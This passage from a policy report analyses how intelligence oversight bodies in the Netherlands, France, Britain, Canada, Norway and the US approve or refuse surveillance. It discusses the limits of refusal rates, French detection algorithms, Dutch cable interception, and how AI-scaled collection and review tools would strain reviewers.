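Requests also differ in how much they let an agency collect, but a refusal rate gives them all the same weight. One new access point on a cable can bring in more people's data than a hundred phone taps. In questions published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), Dutch senators quoted the TIB's finding that the agencies intercepted traffic from more access points in 2025, which increased the intercepted data streams.

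### Two agencies with the same refusal rate

Even if two bodies counted in the same way, their rates could mislead, because the agencies choose what to submit. For example, two agencies might each have 1,000 possible operations in a year, 100 of them unlawful. The first expects refusals and withholds 90 of the unlawful operations, and its reviewer rejects the other ten. The second submits everything, and its reviewer rejects ten of the unlawful operations. Both reviewers refuse about 1% of what they receive, although the second approves 90 unlawful operations and the first approves none.

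| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Possible operations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unlawful ones among them | 100 | 100 |
| Withheld by the agency | 90 | 0 |
| Submitted | 910 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal rate | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Unlawful operations that go ahead | 0 | 90 |

The rates are almost equal, but the second agency carries out 90 unlawful operations and the first carries out none.

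A reviewer with a low refusal rate may, like the first one, lead agencies to withhold operations they expect it to refuse. French services do seem to have learned what the CNCTR will not accept. But defenders could make the same claim for a reviewer who never read the files. Even the first reviewer may not deserve credit for all 90 withheld operations, because the agency's own lawyers might have stopped some of them anyway.

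An agency can also be too cautious in anticipating refusals. If the first agency withheld requests for 200 lawful operations as well, its reviewer would reject ten requests out of 710, or 1.4%. The refusal rate would rise although nobody was any safer from unlawful surveillance, and the agency would lose those operations.

A refusal rate above zero still shows that the reviewer doesn't approve everything. If a body counts in the same way every year, a sudden change in its refusal rate is a reason to look for a cause. The reasons for refusals can be more informative than the rate, since they show what the agency and the reviewer disagree about.

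### What would tell the two agencies apart

The most direct method is to audit operations that the reviewer approved. The first agency has 900 of these, all lawful. The second has 990, and 90 of them (about 9%) are unlawful. An auditor who picked 30 of the second agency's files at random would have about a 94% chance of including at least one unlawful operation, but would be unlikely to recognise it if they saw only the papers that the reviewer saw and read the law in the same way.

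Britain is building something similar. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) includes the judicial commissioners who approve warrants and the inspectors who check how agencies and police forces use them. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), a new computer system will let the commissioners flag particular warrants for the inspectors. This should help inspectors find problems in doubtful cases. The inspectors would also need to check some unflagged warrants to estimate how many unlawful operations the commissioners miss.

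Abandoned drafts would be evidence that an agency anticipates refusals. The first agency should have about 90 of them, perhaps each with a lawyer's note explaining why it would fail, and the second should have none. For requests that an agency amends or withdraws after submitting them, researchers would need to know what changed.

Questions are a sign that a reviewer is reading requests closely. A reviewer who refuses ten requests and asks questions about 300 is probably doing more than one who refuses ten and asks about none, although many questions can also mean that the agency writes poor requests.

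Finally, an oversight office could test reviewers by adding fictitious requests with a known legal defect to the real ones, or by giving the same file to two reviewers who don't consult each other. The second agency's reviewer would approve about nine in ten of the defective requests. Appeals test reviewers in a similar way on real requests, because a court checks the reviewer's answer, but the TIB and the CNCTR have faced only one such test between them.

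### An American court with two approval rates

Part of this information is public in the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides on requests to tap phones or search property for intelligence purposes. Its rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants the court to consider it. If the judges raise concerns, the government can change or withdraw the application before filing a final version.

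The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counts final applications. In 2025 the court approved all 250 that asked for electronic surveillance, and modified the orders in eight of them. Since 2015, the law has also required the court system to publish its own figures, which it does in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. These figures start from the proposed applications, including those for physical searches:

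| Outcome in 2025 | Proposed applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

The court approved every application when only final applications are counted, but it declined to grant 39% of applications as proposed. The difference was larger for access to business records, where the court modified all three proposed applications and none of the three final ones.

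James Boasberg, a former FISA court judge, has cited the court's modifications to answer the criticism that it is a rubber stamp. He said judges required the government to modify about 20% of applications, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. He gave the example of a judge asking how the agency knows that the target will use a computer "as opposed to his wife". The agency could respond by dropping the computer from the application or merely by explaining itself better. The published totals don't show how much the 82 modifications in 2025 narrowed the surveillance.

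These rates also leave out collection that needs no court order. In 2025 the FBI made 29,203 requests by national security letter, which it can use to demand certain records, such as phone or bank records, without a judge's approval.

One denial can also matter much more than another. The court approves certifications, each of which lets agencies collect a whole category of foreign intelligence and choose the foreign targets themselves. It denied a certification on drug trafficking on 20 February 2025 and approved a new one on 9 April, according to IC News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*. During those seven weeks, the denial may have held up more surveillance than the three full denials of applications did.

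### Thirteen refusals in Britain

British judicial commissioners refused 13 of the 7,215 applications made in 2024 in the categories for which IPCO reports refusals, or about 0.2%. The figures cover police forces as well as intelligence agencies, and the published breakdown does not give a separate rate for the agencies.

Refusal rates also differ widely between powers, which the overall rate does not show. The commissioners refused eight of 3,036 applications to hack particular targets (0.3%) and one of 3,059 to intercept their communications. They refused three of 144 requests to retain confidential communications between lawyers and clients (2.1%). In another 93 cases they asked for clarification from outside their office, and approved most of these after the applicant explained or revised the request.

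They approved all 27 applications for bulk interception. Each warrant lists the purposes for which the agencies may examine the data, and the vast majority of the agencies' bulk warrants include the full range of purposes. In 2024 the commissioner was satisfied that the purposes met the legal test, but he has been discussing with the government whether the list should be more specific. If the purposes are broad enough, even a strict judge will have few grounds to refuse a warrant.

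The British and American rates don't establish which country's judges prevent more unlawful surveillance. The American court's 39% is far higher than the British rate, but it includes changes to proposed applications. British officials may make similar changes before a commissioner sees the request.

A refusal rate also doesn't measure what goes wrong after approval. According to IPCO's latest annual report, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, cannot account for thousands of portable storage devices, some of which may contain data it intercepted or hacked (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). In a small number of cases, GCHQ also wrongly linked phone numbers or online accounts to terrorism. This led to five stops at ports or airports, where officers detained people and copied data from their devices. IPCO concluded that GCHQ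 could not have foreseen the problem, so a stricter approval process might not have prevented it.

### How to get a high acceptance rate

A review body can raise its acceptance rate by recommending smaller changes. If inspectors tell an agency to correct a form and to delete a database about two million people, and the agency only corrects the form, the acceptance rate is 50%. If the inspectors had made ten more recommendations about forms and the agency had accepted them all, the rate would have been 92%, although the agency would still have the database.

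Agreement can also come long before any change. In 2024, IPCO inspected every undercover police unit in the UK and made 17 recommendations. The police chief who leads on undercover work endorsed all of them, an acceptance rate of 100%. When IPCO reported this, it had not yet shared its observations and an action plan with the units.

Vague agreement is harder to classify. The same cautious reply from CSE could have raised the CSE Commissioner's rate and would lower NSIRA's.

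Some recommendations take years to carry out. IPCO has repeatedly warned about the outdated computer system that law enforcement agencies use to manage intercepted material, and in 2024 it still saw no coherent plan to replace the system. Martin reports that IPCO had raised the issues underlying the missing storage devices several years earlier. GCHQ now says it has acted on all of IPCO's recommendations. It has apparently audited its devices, but it is unclear whether the audit established how many are missing.

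A correction may not last even after it is completed, as with the Norwegian PST's data on dead people. A rejected recommendation can also have more effect than an accepted one, as with CSIS's stored metadata.

A more useful record would show how the agency answered each recommendation, whether an inspector then found that the practice had changed, and whether the change was still in place at another check a year or two later. It would also include what the agency had to spend or give up to comply.

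### Before and after a change in power

Comparing the same country before and after a reform avoids some of these problems, because the agencies stay the same. The Dutch reforms of 2018 and 2024 and the French reform of 2021 changed how much force a review body's decisions had, but in each case other things changed at about the same time.

When the TIB started work in 2018, the Dutch agencies also received new powers. *Plots, murders, and money* (Cayford, Pieters and Hijzen, 2018) describes the commission as a counterweight to these powers, which included collecting all the data traffic in an area to search for a terrorist and hacking the phones of suspects' possible acquaintances. The unfamiliar powers could have caused any later increase in lawbreaking by the agencies, and the commission might not have been the only reason for a decrease. The TIB's refusal rate also can't be compared with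 an earlier one, because for most methods no independent body had to approve the minister's permission before 2018.

The temporary law of July 2024 moved some power from the TIB to the CTIVD and the courts, but the TIB's refusal rate shows no clear trend around that time. Even a clear change would have been hard to interpret, because the number of requests rose by over 30% in 2024, which Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten* attributes to geopolitical developments. The law also took effect mid-year, and for more than a year the agencies could not use all of it.

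Comparing requests under the two laws within one year removes some of these complications. In 2025 the TIB refused 4.3% of the requests under the temporary law and 4.5% of the others. These rates are hard to compare because operations against Russian or Chinese hackers differ from most of the agencies' other work. There were also only 70 requests under the temporary law, so the underlying refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

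The French reform is a limited test because prime ministers were already following every opinion and the rise in unfavourable opinions had begun before the reform. It otherwise looks like a cleaner test, since the same commission continued to give opinions and only the consequences of ignoring them became more serious.

In the dispute over the Dutch bulk datasets, ministers declined advice but obeyed an order. Although this is a single case, it is better evidence than any of these reforms. A statistical comparison would need many such disputes, and the public record has very few.

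### What researchers have compared

Academic studies have mostly compared how countries organise oversight, including each body's legal mandate, membership, resources and powers. In one study, Hans Born and colleagues compared eight countries, including Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States. According to a summary by Cayford and colleagues, Born's group concluded that oversight is strong when a body is independent of the government, has proper investigative powers, can see documents and keep secrets, and has enough staff. Binding power is not among these conditions, but the summary gives only examples. Such comparisons can identify what well-designed bodies have in common, but they don't measure how much unlawful surveillance those bodies prevent.

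Loch Johnson, an American scholar of intelligence oversight, found that its success depends partly on how motivated the overseers are and how well the government cooperates with them. Research on the Netherlands described oversight there as informal and lacking political weight.

Cayford and colleagues instead asked whether overseers check that surveillance works. They collected about 150 public documents from 2006 to 2016 by bodies that oversee the NSA, the CIA and GCHQ, and analysed every mention of effectiveness, cost and proportionality. The bodies rarely examined whether a surveillance programme achieved its goal. Only the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did so explicitly and on its own initiative, when Congress and the president asked it to review two NSA programmes. The only other evaluation followed a complaint about wasted money.

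This matters for refusal rates because a proportionality test weighs an intrusion against its benefit. A reviewer who doesn't check the benefit has to rely on the agency's account of it, and may approve requests that a better-informed reviewer would refuse. Overseers may have examined effectiveness in secret documents that the researchers could not see. Still, the board that went furthest in examining effectiveness has only advisory power, while the surveillance court, which can refuse applications, was among the bodies whose published work did not go as far.

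### Is binding power essential?

FRA calls the power to issue binding decisions "essential", though not sufficient by itself. It bases this on a comparison of EU countries' laws and on fieldwork in those countries. The case for binding power is simplest when an agency and its reviewer disagree about the law. The agency usually has lawyers who can defend its interpretation, and it can carry on unless someone else can settle the dispute. Norway's PST carried on this way for five years with its airline passenger lists.

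Wills and Buckland (2012), in *Access to Information by Intelligence and Security Service Oversight Bodies*, call access to information "the lifeblood of oversight bodies". They argue that a body with blind spots can do more harm than no oversight, because the public will wrongly believe that somebody is checking everything. In their view, the law should let the oversight body decide what information it needs. They draw on an earlier study for the European Parliament and a closed workshop of senior overseers and academics, so their conclusions reflect experience more than measurement.

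Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner can block warrants, but in 2023 that power did not guarantee him access to documents. The foreign secretary refused to show him some that year, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024, according to his office.

Agencies can also mislead a court with binding power. In a case about an MI5 agent known as Agent X, an officer departed from the agency's "neither confirm nor deny" policy when he spoke to a BBC journalist. He didn't report it, and others at MI5 knew but let a false account become established. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, that account featured in three sets of legal proceedings, although the agent's file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry.

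Judges on the American court get far more applications changed than they deny. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court system's figures include applications that the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them as submitted. The government has a strong reason to listen to the judges' concerns because they can refuse an application. The changes are therefore evidence for dialogue backed by binding power, and supporters of dialogue can't use them to show what it would achieve without that power.

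The Norwegian and Canadian cases come closer to separating the effect of binding power from the effect of access. Norway's EOS Committee has wide access but can't give orders, and an order might have ended PST's collection of airline lists sooner. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner can refuse an authorization but sees only the minister's papers. A commissioner would have had to know that CSE was sharing information about Canadians with foreign partners before being able to stop it.

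## Would these powers constrain automated, AI-scaled collection?

Most of these powers take effect when an agency asks for permission. An officer writes a request, a minister signs it, and a reviewer reads the papers. Automation can expand surveillance in three ways, and only one of them gives the reviewer more to read:

- More requests: software drafts applications to tap all forty of the engineer's colleagues in an afternoon.
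- More people per request: one permission lets an agency scan the traffic of everybody on the engineer's phone network.
- More analysis of data already held: new software goes through calls that the agency recorded years ago and lists everyone who mentioned her.

| How automation adds scale | Powers that apply | Where they run out | Evidence or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More requests | The TIB's refusals, the CNCTR's opinions, courts that issue warrants | The reviewer falls behind, and in France silence on an ordinary request counts as an opinion | Dutch requests grew by 3.8% in 2025; a tenfold rise is hypothetical |
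| More people per request | The same bodies, and Canada's Intelligence Commissioner for whole programmes | Parliament can remove the test that limited coverage | French algorithms and Dutch cable interception already work this way |
| More analysis of data already held | Mostly later review | New software may not require a new request | Reviewers have documented trouble with stored data; AI's effect on it is inference |

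### Six algorithms on the French networks

Since 2015, French law has allowed automated systems to search connection data, such as who contacted whom and from where, for signs of a threat. Sabine Thillaye, who examined the latest bill on the subject for the National Assembly's law committee, explained how they work in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 52* (2026). Together with the law that followed, her account gives these steps:

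1. An intelligence service tells the GIC, the prime minister's technical office, what it wants to detect. The GIC designs an algorithm for that purpose.
2. The CNCTR gives an opinion, and the prime minister authorises the algorithm and its parameters.
3. The GIC requires telecom companies to supply a massive volume of connection data and runs the algorithm on all of it.
4. The algorithm flags behaviour that matches a combination of clues, such as locations, the kinds of sites visited and contacts. The GIC immediately destroys everything else, and the service never sees it.
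5. To learn who is behind an alert, the service needs a new authorisation from the prime minister, after another CNCTR opinion. It then has 60 days to use the data before the data must be destroyed.

Suppose an algorithm looks for phones that contact a certain foreign number and then go silent near an embassy. It would process the engineer's data along with every other customer's. If she fits the pattern, the service gets an alert without her name and has to ask for the name separately.

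Six algorithms were in service in June 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026), an article on a government report about their use against terrorism. The CNCTR handles about 100,000 requests a year, so the authorisations for six algorithms barely affect its statistics, even though each algorithm can process data about far more people than a phone tap can.

### Why the Constitutional Council struck out web addresses

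Parliament first allowed the technique only against terrorism and only on connection data. It added full web addresses in 2021, and foreign interference and threats to national defence in 2024. In 2025 it tried to add organised crime involving drugs and weapons.

On 12 June 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down that extension, along with the existing provision that let the services' algorithms use full web addresses. The Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur un projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026), the French Council of State's advice to the government on the next bill, explains the reasoning. A full address can show what someone is reading as well as which site they visit, and on a search engine it often contains their search terms. Because Parliament had set no conditions about what the addresses could reveal, the Constitutional Council held that the law failed to balance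 security against privacy.

The ruling left automated scanning itself intact. Vincent Caure, who had helped steer the 2025 law through the National Assembly, told the law committee that the Council had objected to the safeguards, not to the principle of using algorithms against organised crime.

This is the clearest case of a French institution making the state give up part of an automated capability, and it was a constitutional court reviewing a statute. The CNCTR had pointed out that web addresses mix connection data with content, but it reviews requests under existing law and cannot strike it down.

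### The second attempt

The government put both features back into a 2026 bill updating the military spending plan. This time the bill let an algorithm use only web addresses that led to material related to the threat, led to material that there were serious reasons to think somebody was using for such a threat, or had technical features that pointed to one.

The Council of State saw no constitutional obstacle to adding organised crime as a purpose. It reasoned that the mass use of personal data comes from the technique, not from the number of purposes it serves. That is right about the scanning, since the GIC can search the same traffic for terrorists and for drug traffickers. But each new purpose brings its own patterns and alerts, so the services are likely to ask for the names of more people.

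Members of the law committee were divided. Arnaud Saint-Martin, of the left-wing La France insoumise, accused the government of forcing through measures that the Constitutional Council had already rejected. Philippe Gosselin, a conservative who once sat on the data protection authority, supported the extension but warned against sliding into mass surveillance.

The National Assembly adopted the final text on 1 July 2026, as the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026) records. It became law on 16 August. Article 32 of the *Loi n° 2026-791 programmation militaire* (2026) restores web addresses within those limits and allows algorithms against organised crime until 1 July 2029. On that date the technique reverts to terrorism alone, unless parliament changes the law again. (The article also requires a government report before 1 July 2026, a deadline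 that had passed before the law existed.)

### What happens if the commission says nothing

The CNCTR previously had 72 hours to consider an algorithm. The draft that the Council of State examined in March gave it seven days when the algorithm used web addresses. Under the final law, all nine members consider a first request together and have 30 days, or 45 if it involves web addresses.

If they miss that deadline, the prime minister may still sign the authorisation, but nobody may run the algorithm until the Council of State has ruled. The prime minister can't claim urgency to avoid the wait. For an ordinary phone tap, the prime minister may go ahead once the CNCTR's deadline has passed, so an overloaded commission doesn't hold up a tap the way it holds up a new algorithm.

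The court might not add much scrutiny, though. The new law uses the existing procedure, so the special panel would have 24 hours to rule on a system that the commission had failed to assess in a month or more.

The rule on silence also covers only the first request. For renewals, the CNCTR has seven days, and the article doesn't provide for an automatic stop if it misses that deadline. Requests to identify people after an alert follow the ordinary procedure, and the ban on claiming urgency doesn't cover them. Judging by the wording, the strongest protection applies when an algorithm starts, and the ordinary rules apply to everything it later produces.

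Two other provisions give the commission information about the algorithms. The first authorisation lasts only two months, and a request for renewal must include the number of detections the algorithm made and an analysis of their relevance. The CNCTR also has permanent, direct access to the algorithms and their data. The GIC must inform the CNCTR of every change, and the CNCTR can make recommendations in response. The article does not specify how large a change must be to require a new authorisation.

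### When alerts turn back into requests

Because of the identification step, wider coverage eventually produces more requests. Suppose an algorithm covers 10 million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack. It correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, producing 90 useful alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so 92% of the people flagged are innocent. Six such algorithms would produce about 6,500 alerts, and sixty about 65,000. If the services asked to identify everyone flagged by the sixty, the CNCTR's caseload would rise by nearly two thirds.

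These numbers are invented, and the real ones may be far lower. Thillaye told the committee that little data remains after the filtering, partly because the services have to be able to deal with it. But how much they can deal with depends on how many analysts they have. If AI could investigate alerts, a service could lower the algorithm's threshold and follow up many more alerts. Each identification would still require a second CNCTR opinion, but reviewers would have to keep up with the pace of AI investigations.

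Thillaye also said that the algorithms don't learn and only sort the data they are given. A reviewer can therefore read the parameters and know what the system looks for. If a model had learned its criteria from past cases, the reviewer would have to test it on examples and might still not know why it flagged the engineer. If the model kept learning after approval, every update could count as a change. The French system provides evidence about reviewing fixed rules, but the same procedure might not work as well for learning systems.

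### Dutch cables: more streams, one test fewer

The Dutch agencies have had the power to intercept internet cable traffic in bulk since 2018. They first take snapshots of data streams to find out whether the traffic could help an investigation (the exploration phase), then intercept chosen streams for intelligence (the production phase). The 2017 act required them to justify exploration separately for each customer channel, meaning an individual stream on the cable. The temporary law of 2024 dropped the targeting requirement for exploration, so the agencies no longer have to justify it for each channel.

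To explore 50 channels on a cable, the agencies used to need a reason for each one. Under the temporary law, they can give one broader justification for all 50. The TIB's decision is still binding, but the TIB can no longer refuse a request because its targeting is too broad.

The agencies have been exploring cables under the temporary law since late October 2024. According to the TIB, they explored more streams and more kinds of streams in 2025 than before. Production also grew, with the agencies intercepting at more access points, using the results in more investigations and assigning larger teams to the work. The TIB received more requests for cable interception too, but its total caseload rose by only 3.8%, and requests under the temporary law made up 1.5% of it. The total number of requests therefore doesn't show how much cable interception grew.

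The TIB is not convinced that the results of cable interception justify the intrusion. In some investigations the yield was roughly comparable to that of a targeted hack. In others interception seemed to produce nothing, while other methods moved the investigation forward. The TIB concluded that the volume of data so far appears out of proportion to the relevant information obtained, and it made much the same point in its report for 2024. It accepts, however, that the method can be useful.

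The TIB has a binding power and says it considers yield when the agencies ask for renewals, but it gives no count of cable requests it refused on this ground. It expressed concern two years running, and interception grew in the meantime. It may have given a new capability time to produce results, which would be reasonable, since nobody can measure a cable's yield before tapping it. But the longer the agencies invest in equipment and teams, the harder it becomes for the TIB to refuse.

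AI could also change the outcome of the proportionality test. At present, the low yield is an argument against renewal. Better software might find more intelligence in the same traffic, and the agencies could then argue that the interception had become proportionate. They might be right about the benefit, but the software would find more by examining more people's data more closely, so the intrusion would also grow. A reviewer who counted only the extra intelligence would approve more collection as analysis improved.

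### Searching what the agency already has

Analysts might look up a few hundred numbers a year in the customer file of two million names that an agency copied from a foreign phone company. An AI system could compare all two million customers with every other dataset the agency holds and rank them by how suspicious they look. The agency would have collected nothing new, and the TIB might have nothing new to approve, even though the system would have scored people whose entries no analyst would ever have opened.

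Some existing powers would apply. The CTIVD could order the agency to stop using the file if the minister unlawfully extended its storage, and Norway's Intelligence Service would need a court's permission to search its stored cable metadata. In Canada, NSIRA could only recommend changes.

France's requirement for a second authorisation is the most direct answer to this problem, because a service must get an outside opinion before it learns the name of anyone the software flags. But the requirement in Article 32 applies to alerts from the network algorithms, not to similar software that a service runs over hard disks it has hacked, where the data usually already includes names. The CNCTR would have to discover that use in an inspection, and the hacked data is still only gradually moving to a central store.

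The amount of this kind of data is also growing. CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025) describes increasing use of the most intrusive techniques. An analyst who opens a copied hard disk may have time to read only what relates to the investigation. Software can read all of it, including medical records and letters, so it removes a protection that people have had partly because analysts lacked time. A review body can't restore that protection by refusing a new request if the agency doesn't need to make one to use the software.

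The TIB reports that agencies from different countries increasingly process data together, but their review bodies hardly cooperate yet. A working group of review bodies, including those of the Netherlands, Canada, Norway and Britain, has identified a gap in the oversight of joint activities. If a Dutch agency supplies half of a dataset and a Norwegian one runs the software, each reviewer may see only its own country's part.

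### What a tenfold increase would do to the reviewers

The TIB had 15.1 full-time posts in 2025, which works out to about 306 requests per post. The table compares that year with two hypothetical futures. It assumes 1,600 working hours per post and, purely for illustration, that each request now covers 100 people.

| | 2025 | Ten times the requests | Same requests, ten times the people in each |
|---|---|---|---|
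| Requests | 4,615 | 46,150 | 4,615 |
| Requests per post | 306 | 3,056 | 306 |
| Staff time per request | 5.2 hours | 31 minutes | 5.2 hours |
| Posts needed at the 2025 pace | 15.1 | 151 | 15.1 |
| People per request | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Staff time per person affected | 3.1 minutes | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |

The time available per person falls by the same amount in both cases. The first would be obvious because requests would pile up, the agencies would complain and the TIB would ask for more staff. In the second, the TIB would still decide most requests within a week and its refusal rate might not change, but each mistaken approval would affect ten times as many people.

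Hiring would only partly solve the first problem, because three members make the decisions. If all three consider every request and do nothing else in a 40-hour week, they have 27 minutes for each. With ten times as many requests, they would have less than three minutes. The TIB would need several panels, which might disagree about the law.

At the average growth rate since 2022, requests would take about 15 years to increase tenfold, and at the 2025 rate about 60. But officers have had to write those requests, which limits how many they can make, and AI drafting could remove that limit. It could also reduce refusals for careless omissions, since software can easily check that a request mentions every user of a phone and every legal criterion. The refusal rate might then fall while the agencies made many more requests.

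The TIB already sees requests becoming more complex, most likely because technology is developing. It hired three advisers in 2025 and expects to need more as the agencies' budgets grow.

France shows that a body can keep up with far more requests per person, at least on paper. The CNCTR had 22 staff in 2025, so its roughly 100,000 requests come to about 4,500 per person. That is about 15 times the TIB's figure and well above what the TIB would face after a tenfold rise. The comparison is rough, because the French figure is based on headcount and the Dutch one on full-time posts. The CNCTR's staff also carry out inspections, its nine members share the work on opinions, and many of its requests are for simple lists of past calls.

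The workload figures don't show whether the French requests are easy enough to review at that speed or the review is thin. They do show how much the effect of a backlog depends on the rule for what happens when the reviewer hasn't answered. If requests rose tenfold and the TIB could still decide only 89 a week, about 800 others would join the queue every week, and ordinary operations in the queue could not start. If the CNCTR fell behind in the same way, the prime minister could approve the waiting phone taps without its opinion.

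A Dutch backlog on that scale would probably not last. The ministers already want a statutory deadline for the TIB. If hundreds of operations were waiting, parliament would face great pressure to let those operations start without a ruling.

### Logs, tools and samples

Reviewers could use automation too. The simplest form is a log of every search in the agency's systems, showing who or what ran it and under which permission. A program could then check whether each search falls within its permission and whether any data has been kept past its deadline. This would help the Dutch agencies keep track of review periods for their bulk datasets.

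But a log contains only what its designers chose to record. If the agencies didn't recognise a collection as a bulk dataset, the program would not apply the bulk rules to it. Compliance software can also fail unnoticed for years, as the Norwegian PST's program for flagging data on dead people did.

A reviewer could go further and use AI to read requests and choose which ones need human attention. If the TIB received 46,150 requests and the same share deserved refusal as in 2025, 2,060 of them would deserve refusal. A tool that caught nine in ten of those would miss 206, as many as the TIB refused in all of 2025. Human reviewers also miss things, so the tool might still do better than a tired adviser with half an hour per file. To find out, the TIB would have to have people review a random sample of the requests the tool had cleared.

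The TIB would probably have to get such an AI tool from the government or from the agencies it supervises, rather than build one itself. Its budget for 2025 was €2.15 million, and more than 85% of that went on staff and members' fees, leaving roughly €320,000 for premises, computing and other office costs. It was still preparing to introduce a document management system, which it planned to start using in early 2026.

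This kind of dependence already exists in France, where the GIC builds and runs the algorithms and provides the systems through which the CNCTR inspects much of the surveillance. The GIC's separation from the intelligence services is a safeguard, but it comes under the prime minister, who authorises the surveillance. If the CNCTR also relied on the GIC for software to detect errors, it could miss the same problems that the GIC misses in its own systems. The CNCTR would need at least its own test cases and someone able to check the code.

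Sampling needs much less technology. If 1% of an agency's searches are unlawful, an inspector who checks about 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The required sample is nearly the same size whether the agency ran 50,000 searches or 50 million, so a small team can detect a common fault however much the agency automates. To have the same chance of finding a fault that affects one search in 1,000, the inspector would need to check about 3,000.

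A sample can show that a system is faulty, but it does little to help the people outside the sample. At a fault rate of 1%, 50 million searches would include 500,000 unlawful ones, of which the inspector might have found three. The agency would then have to trace the cause and correct the rest. Under current law, sampling also can't replace prior approval, because the TIB has to rule on each request. Sampling suits bodies such as the CTIVD and NSIRA, which inspect what agencies have already done. It works only if the inspector chooses the sample from a complete record.

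### Stopping a whole system

There is a strong case for subjecting automated systems to the continuous, binding supervision that the TIB and the CTIVD want from their planned successor. A reviewer who finds a fault in a sample could stop the software before it repeats the fault many more times. Advice would probably take longer to stop it. Although Norway's Intelligence Service agreed with the EOS Committee, it took more than eight months after the committee's first question to stop storing email subject lines.

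France has part of this arrangement. The CNCTR can monitor an algorithm while it runs, but if it finds a problem, it has to recommend a change and, if the recommendation is not followed, go to the Council of State. The CTIVD already has such a power over some Dutch operations, but had not used it by the end of 2025.

Reviewers may hesitate to use a power with such large consequences. The TIB has already made a special effort to avoid interrupting a single long-running operation. An AI system that supported hundreds of investigations would be harder to stop than one operation. The agency would cite every investigation that depended on the system, and the reviewer could seldom check all those claims in a day.

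A narrower power would be easier to use. A reviewer could suspend one parameter, dataset or purpose and leave the rest running, much as Canada's Intelligence Commissioner strikes out a single clause of an authorization and approves the rest. This works only if the agency has built the system so that its parts can be switched off separately. A reviewer would therefore need to ask for that design before approving the system, when a refusal still causes the agency relatively little difficulty.
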